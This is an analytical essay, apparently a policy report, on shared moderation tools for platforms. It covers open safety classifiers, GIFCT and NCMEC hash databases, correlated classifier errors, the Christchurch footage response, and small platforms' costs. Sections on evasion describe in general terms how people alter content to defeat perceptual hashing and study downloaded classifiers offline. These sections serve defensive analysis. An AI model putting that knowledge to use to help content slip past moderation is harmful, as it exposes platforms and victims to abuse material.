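Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion is misplaced in hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, 10 people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They accept that separate algorithms would get more people hired if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but they consider this unrealistic because it would mean that separate algorithms created more jobs. The fixed threshold does fit moderation, where a platform can approve every post that passes, so their main reply to the worry doesn't work for shared classifiers.

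Another of their results strengthens the case against shared classifiers. In a simple model of learning, people repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality, each time picking the one that has done better so far. If everyone shares the same information, an unlucky start can make them all abandon the better option for good. Separate groups are more likely to discover which option is better, because some will keep trying the better one. Hedden and Raghavan consider this a strong reason for variety where one person's choice doesn't limit anyone else's, as with posts. If every forum hides reclaimed slurs, no forum finds out whether leaving them up would cause trouble.

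Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in a shared algorithm, since discrimination may be easier to find and fix when all outcomes depend on one ranking. Flaws in an open classifier are likewise easier to find, because a researcher who tests one model learns about every platform that runs it. Fixing them still depends on whether the corrected version reaches those platforms.

### Whether open classifiers agree

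Safety classifiers often disagree, so a platform may be able to avoid one model's mistakes by choosing another. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million sentences assembled from templates. On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems were more consistent about hate based on race, gender or sexual orientation than about hate based on education or interests. For insults against "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.417 to 0.943.

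These scores exaggerate the practical disagreement, because a score of 0.6 from one system may mean the same as 0.9 from another. A platform can adjust its threshold to account for the difference. Most of the seven systems were also general-purpose models or hosted services, not open safety classifiers.

Open classifiers also seem to differ from one another. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that they apply inconsistent safety policies. In *Policy Over Purpose*, three of them judged the same 300 posts containing slurs, about 59% of which were reclaimed uses. ShieldGemma had an F1 score of 0.45 at recognizing reclaimed uses. WildGuard, a chatbot filter, flagged all of them and so scored zero. Whether a post stayed up would have depended heavily on which model the platform used.

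Variety among models doesn't protect everyone equally, though. The systems in that study generally did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. If one model flagged a Black user's post, a platform with another model might allow it, but on most platforms that user would still be more likely to be flagged than other users. Protection also varied by language in Sabadin's tests of eleven languages, where several systems performed close to chance in Arabic.

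Disagreement between classifiers is also a problem in itself. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that arbitrary decisions affect content about some social groups more than others. A user may reasonably object if a platform removes a post only because it chose one vendor over another.

#### Measuring shared mistakes

Using a different developer's model doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of general-purpose models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Shared errors were more common when two models had the same developer or architecture, and when both were more accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had not announced any direct relationship.

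That measure doesn't work for moderation with only two labels. If two classifiers both get a harmless post wrong, they must both have called it a violation, so they agree 100% of the time. It is more useful to measure how often both are wrong about the same post. Suppose each classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts. If their errors were independent, about 0.04% of harmless posts would be flagged by both. If the actual figure is 1%, joint mistakes are 25 times as common as independence would predict.

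*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that even this comparison depends on the baseline and the test set. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items even if their errors are independent, because both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. Any two competent models will look alike on a test full of obvious spam but may look very different on hard cases.

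A good test of open safety models would give several of them the same policy and the same large sample of harmless posts, then count the posts that more than one model wrongly flags. ROOST and Musubi planned a similar comparison for a workshop in October 2026, but with far too few examples to measure how correlated the models' mistakes are.

On current evidence, the risk comes mainly from many platforms running the same popular model, and less from all models being alike. But some weaknesses, such as poor performance in particular languages, would remain whichever model a platform chose.

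### Whether separate policies and thresholds help

Defenders of open classifiers can reply that platforms share only a model, and that each platform sets its own rules and threshold. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* emphasizes that organizations using gpt-oss-safeguard don't have to adopt OpenAI's standards.

When platforms write their own policies, a bad rule in one policy doesn't cause the same errors on every platform. If a published policy on terrorism doesn't exempt news reports, every platform that copies it may remove those reports, even if the platforms run different models.

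They do much less to correct mistakes in how the model reads a post. *Policy Over Purpose* tested this by comparing a short task description with one that defined reclaimed and hostile uses. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models repeated words from the definitions, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", and two of them, Llama 3 and WildChat, generally became less accurate. The paper gives only one result each for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard because their output format doesn't vary with the prompt.

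ShieldGemma improved the most. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language was not a violation. But its average score fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hostile ones. According to the paper, the statement had mostly made the model more lenient, not better at telling the two apart. It wrongly flagged fewer posts but was also likely to miss more abuse.

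Separate thresholds have a similar limit, because they help with borderline posts but not with confident mistakes. Suppose three platforms run the same scoring model with the same policy and flag posts above 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. A harmless post that scores 0.6 stays up on two of them, but one that scores 0.97 comes down on all three. The two stricter platforms also flag every post that the most lenient one wrongly flags.

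Partial independence still helps. In the earlier example of ten platforms with a 2% error rate, if half of each platform's errors come from the shared model and half from its own choices, the chance that at least one platform wrongly removes a given picture rises from 2% to about 11%, while the chance that all ten do falls from 2% to 1%. This halves the number of pictures that disappear everywhere, but 1% is still far higher than the practically zero chance under full independence.

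A human check can break the correlation more thoroughly, but only if the moderator makes a fresh judgment. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that moderators who know an image matched a bank of dangerous content may be more inclined to remove it. Written reasoning from a classifier could have the same effect. A platform could test this by hiding the model's verdict from moderators in a random sample of cases and comparing their decisions with those made when the verdict is shown.

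### Correcting a list, a policy and a model

If a mistake does spread, the damage depends partly on how quickly every platform can get a correction.

| | Hash database | Published policy | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correction | Delete the entry | Edit a sentence | Train and release a new version |
| When a platform gets it | When it next accesses the database | When it copies the new text | When it replaces its model |
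| What else could change | Very little | Other decisions under that rule | Decisions on any kind of content |

None of these corrections restores posts that platforms have already removed. Meta had to reverse the cartoon's removals and the account penalties separately.

ROOST presents the permanence of gpt-oss-safeguard as a benefit, calling it a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Permanence does help a platform that fears losing access, as five companies did when GIFCT took over its database. But it also means OpenAI can't recall a version with a serious flaw, and platforms may keep running that version for years.

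A platform can sometimes correct a classifier's mistakes without waiting for a new model. It can add an exception to its policy, send a troublesome category to moderators, or keep its own version of Meta's "ignore" bank, with hashes of images that the classifier has wrongly flagged. Such a list would have kept the Colombian cartoon from being removed. But it wouldn't help someone whose posts are all new, such as a person writing in a dialect that the model misclassifies.

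Developers and platforms would need substitutes for deletion from a central database, since nobody can delete a flaw from every copy of a model. The developer, or an organization such as ROOST, could publish a notice for each serious flaw. Each notice should identify the affected versions and the kind of content they get wrong, and include a few test posts so that platforms can check whether their own policy avoids the problem. Platforms would have to subscribe to these notices, because the developer has no other reliable way to reach them.

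Each platform would also need to record which model version, policy text and threshold produced each decision. When a notice arrived, the platform could find the decisions the flaw might have affected, reclassify those posts and restore any it had wrongly removed. Without these records, it could fix future decisions but would have to rely on users to appeal the old ones.

Platforms would have to use appeals to find classifier flaws that no single platform can see. In the cartoon case, all 215 appeals concerned one image, so Meta's software could easily group them, but appeals against a classifier's mistakes concern different posts on different platforms. To find a pattern, platforms would need to pool their counts of appeals and reversals by model version, language and rule. They could do that without sharing the posts, though a small platform might have too few appeals in a group to publish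 the counts without identifying someone.

Someone also has to act on the results. Meta's engineers received an alert, but the cartoon stayed in the bank for at least another month. A small platform may have no engineer to alert, so a notice about a faulty model would be most useful if it included a temporary fix, such as a tested sentence to paste into the policy.

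## What detection misses and how openness affects evasion

Platforms that share a detection tool also share its gaps. Harmful content gets past detection for three main reasons: it is new and nobody has judged it, it is a copy of known material that changed as people passed it around, or someone changed it on purpose to avoid detection.

| Why the content gets through | Hash database | Classifier | Human review |
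|---|---|---|---|
| It is new | No help until someone finds it and adds a hash | Can flag it if it resembles what the model learned | Can judge it once someone reports or flags it |
| It is a copy that changed by accident | Catches copies within the threshold | May flag it like any other upload | Usually recognizes it, if it reaches a reviewer |
| Someone changed it to avoid detection | Catches some versions, and others once members add them | Catches some versions | Usually recognizes it, if it reaches a reviewer |

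Software can't distinguish an accidental change from a deliberate one, but the difference matters to a platform because people who want to evade detection will try again when detection improves.

### The Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Within a day, the footage had got past detection for all three reasons.

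The footage of the New Zealand attack was new when it was broadcast live. *Combating Terrorist-Related Content Through AI and Information Sharing* (Heller, 2019) reports that GIFCT's database held more than 100,000 hashes, but none was close enough to match. Facebook's classifiers also missed the footage. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) gives Facebook's explanation that the classifiers needed thousands of examples and such attacks are rare. A more sensitive classifier might also have flagged thousands of video game streams, and reviewers could have missed the real attack among them.

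Human review didn't help at first either. The first report of the video came 12 minutes after the live broadcast ended. Facebook fast-tracked reports about recently live videos only if they concerned suicide, so this report went through a different procedure. By the time Facebook removed the video, it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

Once Facebook had hashed the video, matching caught most of the copies. The company removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload and the other 300,000 or so after users had posted them. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) treats the 1.2 million as additional to the 1.5 million, but Facebook's figures include them in that total.

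Rosen attributes the later removals to the number of different versions. Some people worked together to keep uploading copies edited to defeat detection. A broader group, including websites looking for traffic, edited the video for other reasons and unintentionally made it harder to match. Facebook didn't say how many copies came from each group, so it's unclear how many of the 300,000 were deliberate attempts to evade detection.

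Some copies stayed up for other reasons. *Digital Threat Report*, Squire's study for the Southern Poverty Law Center, used commercial matching software to search more than 20 platforms and found 12,246 Christchurch videos from the day of the attack, 43% of them on Twitter. Most of the videos posted in the first days were direct copies of the original. Five years later, dozens of copies of this and two similar attack videos were still online, many unedited. When Squire reported 13 to X, the company replied that they didn't break its rules, then removed 12 after a request for comment. X was a GIFCT member at the time. Better matching wouldn't have helped if X wasn't checking uploads against the database or wasn't acting on the matches.

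### What "more than 800" meant

*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook shared more than 800 visually distinct videos of the attack through GIFCT's database. The companies presented this as a sign of effective cooperation. Douek objected that outsiders could not verify what the number meant or whether it measured success well. The 800 could have included news reports that used short clips, or videos listed by mistake. Outsiders also could not tell what proportion of the versions in circulation the 800 represented.

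GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022), a review of its response to a shooting in Buffalo, New York, defines a visually distinct item as a cluster of hashes whose images or videos a person would see as identical or nearly identical. GIFCT acknowledges that the number of such items doesn't show how many people saw the content or how often users uploaded it. By the end of 2025, the database held 90,772 hashes with the Christchurch label, but this figure counts individual hashes, not visually distinct items, so it isn't comparable to the earlier count of 800 versions.

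GIFCT's figures can still be confusing, so Douek's objection still applies more than six years after Christchurch. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025) reports that members added about 6,681 "visually distinct items" in under two days after an attacker livestreamed a stabbing near Moscow in December 2025. But GIFCT's annual report lists only 6,652 hashes for that attack at the end of the month. Each distinct item must have at least one hash, and the database as a whole averages more than five. The first figure was therefore probably a count of hashes, in which case the number of distinct items would be several times lower.

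### GIFCT's incident response

After Christchurch, GIFCT's members developed a protocol for sharing information and hashes during an attack, and they have revised it several times. Since September 2025, GIFCT has used three types of response. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers footage or other material that an attacker produced, and only this type lets members add hashes of that material under a label for the attack. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers who were active online but produced no media during the attack. An Incident Advisory covers events where the facts are still unclear.

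The response to the Buffalo shooting in May 2022 shows how the process works. Twitch ended the attacker's livestream less than two minutes after the violence began, and at most 28 people had watched it, but someone captured the footage. About two hours after the attack, GIFCT activated its protocol, alerted all its members and let them share hashes. It also informed the US government and its advisory committee. Members added hashes of about 740 distinct images and 130 videos before GIFCT ended the activation the next day, and they could continue adding more afterward.

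In 2025, GIFCT and its members shared information about 113 violent incidents, and GIFCT activated the system for 14 of them. Only two of those activations, for stabbings in Finland and Russia, allowed hash sharing. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 21 activations this year up to October 2, seven with hash sharing. GIFCT added at least six more by October 23, three with hash sharing.

#### Whether it slows the spread

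Some evidence suggests that attack footage has spread less since GIFCT introduced the system. Squire found at least 15,000 videos and audio clips from Christchurch, Buffalo and a 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, over five years. More than 12,000 came from Christchurch on the first day alone. If the total is close to 15,000, Halle and Buffalo together account for fewer than 3,000. But the attacks differed in many ways, and platforms were also improving their own defenses. After Christchurch, for example, Facebook restricted who could livestream.

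Ofcom interviewed experts after the Buffalo shooting, and some credited GIFCT's database and protocol with significantly reducing terrorist images and videos on members' platforms. Ofcom agreed that such initiatives had had "a notable impact". But in the same report, it concluded that industry responses seem to have played very little role in how far footage spread. It based this on a comparison with a shooting in Memphis four months later, when GIFCT also activated the protocol but the footage spread much less widely.

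That comparison can't show whether the protocol works, because GIFCT used it in both cases and it may have helped each time. The comparison suggests that the attacker's following matters a great deal. Far-right networks had a reason to promote the Buffalo footage, while the Memphis attack doesn't appear to have been ideological.

The system also has limited reach. Copies of the Buffalo footage remained on smaller platforms that were outside GIFCT and had no access to the hashes. Tech Against Terrorism, which alerts platforms whether or not they are members, found 105 unique copies of the video and the attacker's manifesto on 26 platforms within five days.

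A better evaluation would compare how quickly members and nonmembers removed copies, and what share each group blocked at upload. According to GIFCT's *Quantitative Indicators of Transparency During an Incident Response* (2023), a GIFCT working group produced a handbook on measuring incident responses, including how widely content spreads. But GIFCT's public summaries still rely on the number of items added to the database. GIFCT (2026) counted about 110 after violence in San Diego in May, and GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) reports about four for an attack in Schongau, Germany, in July. A low count could mean that members blocked the footage early, that few people tried to share it, or that members didn't find other versions.

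### The cost of a looser threshold

Researchers have shown that people can evade perceptual hashing. A platform can respond by loosening its threshold, which catches more altered copies but also flags more harmless images. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) estimates how many harmless images this would flag with a database of 100,000 images on a service the size of WhatsApp, where users share 4.5 billion images a day.

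| Bits that may differ in a PDQ match | Harmless images flagged per day | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | About 1 million | 0.02% |
| 85 | About 130 million | 3% |
| 90 | About 1.6 billion | 36% |

The estimate assumes that one image in ten million is illegal, or 450 a day. Even if the threshold of 70 caught all of them, the platform would flag more than 2,000 harmless images for each illegal one. All three thresholds are much looser than the 30 bits that PDQ's developers suggest. *SoK* (2023), a review of moderation methods for encrypted messaging, instead uses the lowest false-positive rate its authors knew of for a perceptual hash, which gives about 135 false flags a day on the same number of images.

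Adding new versions to the database is often a better response than loosening the threshold, though someone has to find each version first. When Facebook shared its 800 versions of the Christchurch video, other companies could look for close copies of each one without changing how they matched everything else.

Classifiers also face this trade-off. *SoK* found evidence that machine-learning models typically flag more harmless content than perceptual hashing does, though it calls for further work on the best classifiers.

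### PhotoDNA and PDQ

Microsoft and Farid kept PhotoDNA under tight control, while Facebook published PDQ for anyone to use. Both evasion and misuse were reasons for caution. In a passage that Douek quotes, Farid points out that the technology could be misused because it will search for whatever its operator chooses. A government could use it to find political images, for example. Facebook wanted smaller developers and nonprofits to be able to identify abusive content and share hashes.

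Publication quickly allowed independent testing. In the year Facebook released PDQ, Dalins and colleagues found that it handled ordinary changes, such as a new file format, much better than some changes they considered deliberate. PDQ's documentation already included a warning about the latter changes, so platforms could learn about the weakness before relying on the software, and people hoping to exploit it could learn about it too.

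*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash. The algorithms resisted evasion well under limits on the evader that the paper treats as realistic. PDQ was still useful five years after its publication, and outsiders were able to test PhotoDNA even though its distribution was restricted.

PDQ did worse in earlier experiments. McKeown and Buchanan describe a study of more than a million images in which a threshold loose enough to catch the manipulated ones would have produced too many false positives. How robust an algorithm looks depends heavily on how much effort researchers assume an evader will make.

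These laboratory results don't show how often people evade either algorithm in practice, and platforms can't count the altered copies they never find. The evidence therefore doesn't show that secrecy protected PhotoDNA better or that publication made PDQ stronger.

### The case for and against open classifiers

Publishing a classifier reveals more than publishing a hashing algorithm such as PDQ, because the algorithm doesn't include the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads a fixed-taxonomy classifier such as Llama Guard has the whole detector, apart from any changes the platform has made and the threshold it uses.

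The main argument against publishing the model is that evaders can study it in private. If they had to test their material on a hosted service, the operator might notice and close their accounts. With a downloaded model, they can make as many attempts as they like, and a platform receives only the version they finally post. That version may also get past every other platform that uses the same model.

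Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent evasion, because people can still post something and see whether it stays up. Defenders also gain a lot from open weights, because they can test a model before adopting it, retrain it on examples it missed, or combine it with another.

But an evader needs only one weakness in the version a platform is running now, so a small platform that installs fixes slowly could be exposed for months.

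The balance also depends on the type of harm. People who trade child abuse images have a strong reason to study a detector, and few defenders can test one properly because the images are illegal to possess. Publishing a classifier for these images would therefore help evaders more than usual and defenders less, which is a good reason to restrict access to it. The case for openness is stronger for a classifier that filters insults on a forum, because most people who post insults won't download and study a model with 20 billion parameters, and any researcher can legally test how it handles different dialects.

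### Defenses that survive publication

Publishing a model doesn't reveal the policy a platform gives it. An evader who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard can test material against a guessed policy, but the platform's real one may have different rules and exceptions. A private threshold adds some uncertainty. Keeping the policy and threshold private doesn't help much when the model misunderstands the content, since it may then give the wrong answer under almost any policy or threshold. Secrecy also leaves ordinary users unable to follow or challenge the rules. A platform could publish what it prohibits and keep only the model's detailed instructions and thresholds private.

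Using different detectors together gives stronger protection, because material that gets past one may not get past another. During the Christchurch response, Facebook used audio matching to find videos whose images had changed too much for its other software. McKeown and Buchanan report evidence that combining different types of hashing algorithm may make evasion harder. If the main detector catches 80% of copies and a second one catches half of the rest, the platform catches 90%. The second detector will add less if both tend to miss the same copies.

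Adding a second detector, such as audio matching, also adds new false positives. The Christchurch attacker played several songs during the video, some of which were common in unrelated videos. Squire had to discard more than 50,000 music matches, over three times the number of videos and clips the study found from all three attacks. A platform that automatically removed every audio match would have taken down a lot of harmless material.

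Account-level signals work without recognizing the content. A platform can check whether an account is connected to others it has already banned, even if no detector flags the account's latest upload. Ofcom cites WhatsApp, which combines automated checks of profile images and group names with analysis of the networks around known bad actors. Such signals are less useful against a new account with no history, and they can cast suspicion on people who merely know an offender.

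Human reviewers can recognize a familiar video in a form that software has never seen, and publishing a model doesn't change that. But they can't look at everything. Facebook's 1.5 million removals in a day came to about 17 a second. At 30 seconds per copy, reviewing them would have taken about 520 people working around the clock on that one video. Matching made the work manageable by handling most copies automatically.

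Reviewers should also look at some posts that no detector flagged, since a platform otherwise learns little about what its detectors miss. Random sampling is inefficient when violations are rare. If 100 uploads in a million break a rule, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. The platform will learn more by sampling posts that are spreading quickly or come from accounts with earlier violations, and adding a smaller random sample to catch problems elsewhere.

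## How small platforms depend on shared tools

Most defenses against evasion take money and people. A large company can add a second detector or have reviewers check a sample of unflagged posts. A volunteer who runs a forum alone usually can't, and may have no automatic detection except tools that others provide.

A platform depends on a shared tool when it relies on judgments that it can't check, replace or do without. Suppose a photo service with 200 moderators and a hobby forum with one volunteer check uploads against the same hash list. Both use the list, but only the forum depends on it. The photo service can have trained people look at every match, and if it lost the list, its own classifier would still catch some of the abuse. The forum's volunteer may not know how to judge a match, and without the list the forum would detect nothing automatically.

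### What small platforms gain from sharing

JustPaste.it, a free site for sharing text and images, shows why small platforms want shared tools. Douek describes how supporters of the Islamic State began using it to spread propaganda. Mariusz Żurawek, a 26-year-old Polish man, ran the site alone and struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. He could have removed all Arabic content, but that would have silenced every Arabic-speaking user because of what some posted. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic way to identify and remove the propaganda.

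Douek gives no figures for how much propaganda the site then caught, so the story can't show how well the database worked. But it does show that a small platform without good tools may remove more lawful speech. The reason a platform needs help can also be the reason it can't check that help. Someone who struggles to moderate Arabic posts will also struggle to tell whether a match is propaganda or a news report that quotes it.

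A site like this could never realistically have built an alternative. YouTube spent more than $100 million on its software for finding copyright violations, according to Douek. Small platforms also tend to get more extremist content when large ones crack down. After the messaging app Telegram removed some Islamic State accounts, their users moved to another app, Riot. When Riot acted too, they moved to TamTam, which was smaller and had little capacity to respond.

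Douek also suggests that a small company under pressure from a government could point to an established process as a reason not to remove lawful posts. The same process can shield the company from its users' criticism. If a site explains a removal only by saying that the post matched a database, the user doesn't know who judged the post or why.

### Who gets access

In December 2019, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare complained that the companies most in need of detection tools couldn't get them. In *Announcing the CSAM Scanning Tool, Free for All Cloudflare Customers*, Paine and Graham-Cumming wrote, "You have to get big to get into the club," and added that companies increasingly needed access to the tools in order to grow.

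Some of this difficulty comes from GIFCT's requirements for transparency reports, an appeals process and a human rights commitment. These requirements are reasonable and benefit users. According to GIFCT, four platforms published their first transparency report and four made their first public human rights commitment while working toward membership in 2024. GIFCT also arranged human rights reviews for 11 platforms, so applicants get some help. But someone who runs a site alone still has to fit this work around moderating it.

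JustPaste.it's membership shows that a tiny platform can join, but few other members are like it. The 24 services that had connected to GIFCT's database or were connecting at the end of 2024 include Dropbox, Pinterest, Yahoo and Zoom. Seven of the 24 belong to three companies: Meta (listed along with Facebook and Instagram), Google (with YouTube) and Microsoft (with LinkedIn). The chair of GIFCT's advisory committee expressed hope in its 2024 report that membership would grow beyond subsidiaries.

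At the end of 2025, NCMEC shared its hashes of child abuse images with 78 providers. ROOST writes that thousands of the providers that are registered to report such material under-report it or don't report it at all. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a platform can detect material through an intermediary without receiving the hashes itself. ROOST also says that scarce documentation and opaque application processes keep smaller organizations from using hash matching.

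A platform needs both software that computes hashes and a list to compare them with, as OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* points out, and not every provider offers both. Anyone can download PDQ, but it detects nothing without a list. To make this easier, the Tech Coalition helps eligible companies get a license for PhotoDNA, and the IWF offers small businesses and startups a matching service called Image Intercept. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* says the service takes minimal technical expertise to set up.

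#### Cloudflare's own tool

Cloudflare offered free scanning to all its customers, who then numbered more than two million. It stores copies of their websites to speed up delivery, and its software checks the images in those copies. If an image matches a listed hash, Cloudflare blocks it and notifies the site's owner.

Paine and Graham-Cumming explain that customers wanted different thresholds. An established social network might choose a loose one and have its staff review the matches. A startup running a forum for new parents might also choose a loose threshold but block every match automatically, accepting some false positives, because it had no review team and a single abuse image could ruin its reputation. Even at the same threshold, the startup would depend on Cloudflare's matching much more than the social network would, because nobody would check the results.

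Cloudflare's scanning tool was free, but many small sites still went without it. Owners had to get their own credentials from NCMEC, and many found this too confusing or too much work, according to Truong's *A simpler path to a safer Internet*. INHOPE's *Cloudflare* (2025) reports that the original setup had also inadvertently limited the tool to American companies. Cloudflare dropped the credential requirement in February 2025, and by September monthly adoption had risen by 1,600%. Truong doesn't say how many sites that was, so the starting number may have been small. Even so, price was clearly not the main obstacle, since the tool had always been free.

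### The detection service for Mastodon servers

Federated networks are especially hard for central databases to serve. Thousands of people and groups run their own Mastodon servers, which exchange posts, so an administrator can end up storing an illegal image that a stranger posted on another server. Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), a nonprofit that supports these servers' volunteer moderators, tried to act as an intermediary between the servers and child safety organizations. Those organizations were not open to working with thousands of separate servers, according to a reposted statement that appears to come from IFTAS.

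IFTAS ran a 26-week pilot with eight services, which together had about 30,000 monthly active users. The services ranged in size from fewer than ten accounts to more than 100,000. Their servers automatically sent IFTAS the posts that users wrote or interacted with. IFTAS hashed the images and other media, compared the hashes with several databases and had people review the matches. It sent NCMEC 53 reports covering 80 of the 1.86 million files, or about one file in 23,000, according to IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025).

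Administrators would probably have missed much of this material. People who trade abuse images in direct messages don't report one another, so moderators never hear about it. IFTAS also knew of cases in which someone uploaded illegal images to a server to traumatize its moderators or get its administrator into legal trouble.

The pilot also showed how hard it is to check a shared list. IFTAS found that databases from child protection nonprofits worked far better than those from commercial providers, which produced most of the pilot's few false positives. A server with ten accounts would get too few matches to discover this. Although IFTAS was set up for this work, some matches were beyond its reviewers' expertise, so it didn't report them. An untrained volunteer is even less likely to be able to judge every match.

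The service closed in March 2025 because IFTAS couldn't pay for it. The core technology alone cost more than $60,000 a year, according to IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work*. That is about $2 for each active user in the pilot. IFTAS's recurring donations came to about $400 a month, enough to cover about 8% of the technology cost. Its budget plan with the service included was $1.2 million, much of it for legal work and content review. IFTAS had applied for $300,000 in grants but had no committed funding.

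IFTAS's surveys had consistently shown that server administrators most needed help detecting and reporting child abuse images. When the service ended, IFTAS advised them to ask their web hosts for detection or, if they were Cloudflare customers, to turn on its free scanning. Administrators who took that advice would have replaced a nonprofit that had run out of money with a company that offered the tool as an extra. That may be safer, since Cloudflare has a large business to pay for the scanning, but administrators still have no say in whether it continues.

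### Coop, Osprey and Kyodo

ROOST offers Coop, software that platforms can run themselves. It bought the underlying technology from the startup Cove in July 2025, released a first version in February 2026 and released version 1.0 in June. Version 1.0 added hash-matching features to complement Coop's direct reporting to NCMEC. According to ROOST, newsrooms, fan communities, chat apps and nonprofits use Coop, along with some large platforms. One organization with tens of millions of users told ROOST that switching to Coop had cut its safety team's costs by about 95%. ROOST doesn't name the organization or say what it had been paying, and savings at a service that large aren't a good guide to what a small one would save.

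ROOST also distributes Osprey, a rules engine that Discord developed for investigating and acting on suspicious activity. Its users include Bluesky, Discord and Matrix. All three have engineers who can write and maintain rules, so their experience is little evidence of whether a platform without engineers could use Osprey.

Kyodo, the messaging app, is closer to the kind of platform ROOST wants to help. It pays $260 a month to run Coop for six reviewers, which ROOST says is 60% less than the alternatives, so those would cost about $650. Kyodo's previous review system, which it built itself, could group reports only by user and left a growing backlog. With Coop, its team reviewed about 5,600 cases in one week and sent NCMEC 19 reports in under two weeks. ROOST says those 19 reports were threats to child safety that Kyodo would otherwise have missed.

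These figures come from the tool's publisher, and there was no control group. Kyodo had already been sending reports to NCMEC by hand, so its old system must have been finding some cases, but ROOST doesn't say how many. Some of the 19 might have been found anyway, or the number of cases might have risen as the app grew. Kyodo could have tested the claim by running both systems on the same messages for two weeks and counting the cases that only Coop flagged for reviewers. The evidence that Coop saved the team work is stronger, because Coop replaced manual reporting with a built-in connection.

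Kyodo still relies on outside services. ROOST writes that all the data Kyodo uses for safety stays within Kyodo's own systems, but ROOST's diagram of the setup shows Coop checking content with OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted service. Kyodo can keep its copy of Coop whatever happens to ROOST, but OpenAI could change or withdraw the API. OpenAI warns developers that the API is no substitute for dedicated detection of child abuse images. The API's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

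Coop's documentation was incomplete when Kyodo installed it, and Kyodo needed members of ROOST's community to help it fix errors and reduce the amount of storage Coop used. Kyodo's chief executive says the community fixed one problem within two days. That is better support than many paying customers get, but nobody is contractually obliged to provide it.

### What a free model still costs

Downloading a model costs nothing, but a platform has to pay for most of what surrounds it.

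| Need | What a platform can get free | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | The model's weights | Hardware or rented servers |
| Integration | Code, documentation and community help | Someone to install and maintain it |
| Rules | Published policies | Adaptation and testing |
| Review | Software for sorting and deciding cases | Trained people |
| Legal reporting | A connection to NCMEC | Registration, records and legal advice |

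OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can take a lot of time and computing power. If a platform rents a suitable graphics processor for $1 an hour, running it around the clock costs about $730 a month, nearly three times what Kyodo pays for all its Coop infrastructure. The chat service in the earlier example needed two copies of the model if a small classifier screened messages first, or 58 copies to check every message. With one processor per copy, two copies would cost about $1,460 a month and 58 would cost about $42,000. A processor can often handle several messages at once, so the real bills could be much lower, but even $730 is more than IFTAS received each month in recurring donations.

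Writing a policy takes less money but considerable skill, and preparing examples to test it takes time. A moderator who spends two minutes on each of 500 examples needs about 17 hours to label them, and having a second person label them independently doubles the total. The platform can reuse the labeled examples when it changes models or edits the policy, unless the edit changes the correct labels.

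Reviewers are likely to cost the most. If each of Kyodo's 5,600 weekly cases took one minute, review would take 93 hours a week. At $15 an hour, that is about $6,000 a month, more than 20 times the $260 for infrastructure. A more precise classifier can therefore save a small platform more money than a free one with many false positives. Volunteers would reduce the wage bill but not the hours, and some of the material can harm the people who review it. The Global Network Initiative notes that smaller platforms have less capacity to review content connected to shared signals, which could make wrongful enforcement more likely.

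Platforms need to prepare for legal reporting before their first case. OpenAI advises developers to register with the relevant authority, decide who reviews reports and how to escalate urgent ones, and keep records that investigators can use. Cloudflare blocks matching images for its customers but expects them to file their own reports. When IFTAS closed its service, it had to keep encrypted copies of the reported files for a year in case the police needed them. A hobby forum could easily install a classifier before working out where to store such files lawfully.

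### Why OpenAI's image classifier requires approval

OpenAI's November 2026 classifier for child abuse images is free, but only for approved organizations that can review what it flags and report abuse to NCMEC. They use it through OpenAI's API and can't download it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Other free tools of this kind have similar conditions.

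Results from early users show why review matters. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. Some of the other 28% may have been already known abuse images, but some may not have shown abuse at all. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, but either platform could have accused innocent people of a serious crime if it had automatically banned and reported every flagged user.

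The reporting requirement protects children whom nobody has identified yet. A match with a hash list usually means someone has already assessed the image, while a new image may show abuse that is still going on. If a platform only deleted the new image, investigators might never learn about the child. Vetting also makes it harder for abusers to test altered images on the classifier.

The conditions exclude the platforms with the fewest resources, though ROOST has made them easier to meet. ROOST describes Coop as the only free tool that offers both review and reporting to NCMEC, and OpenAI connected the classifier to Coop at launch. A small platform can therefore get all the software it needs for free, but it still has to find people who can do the reviewing.

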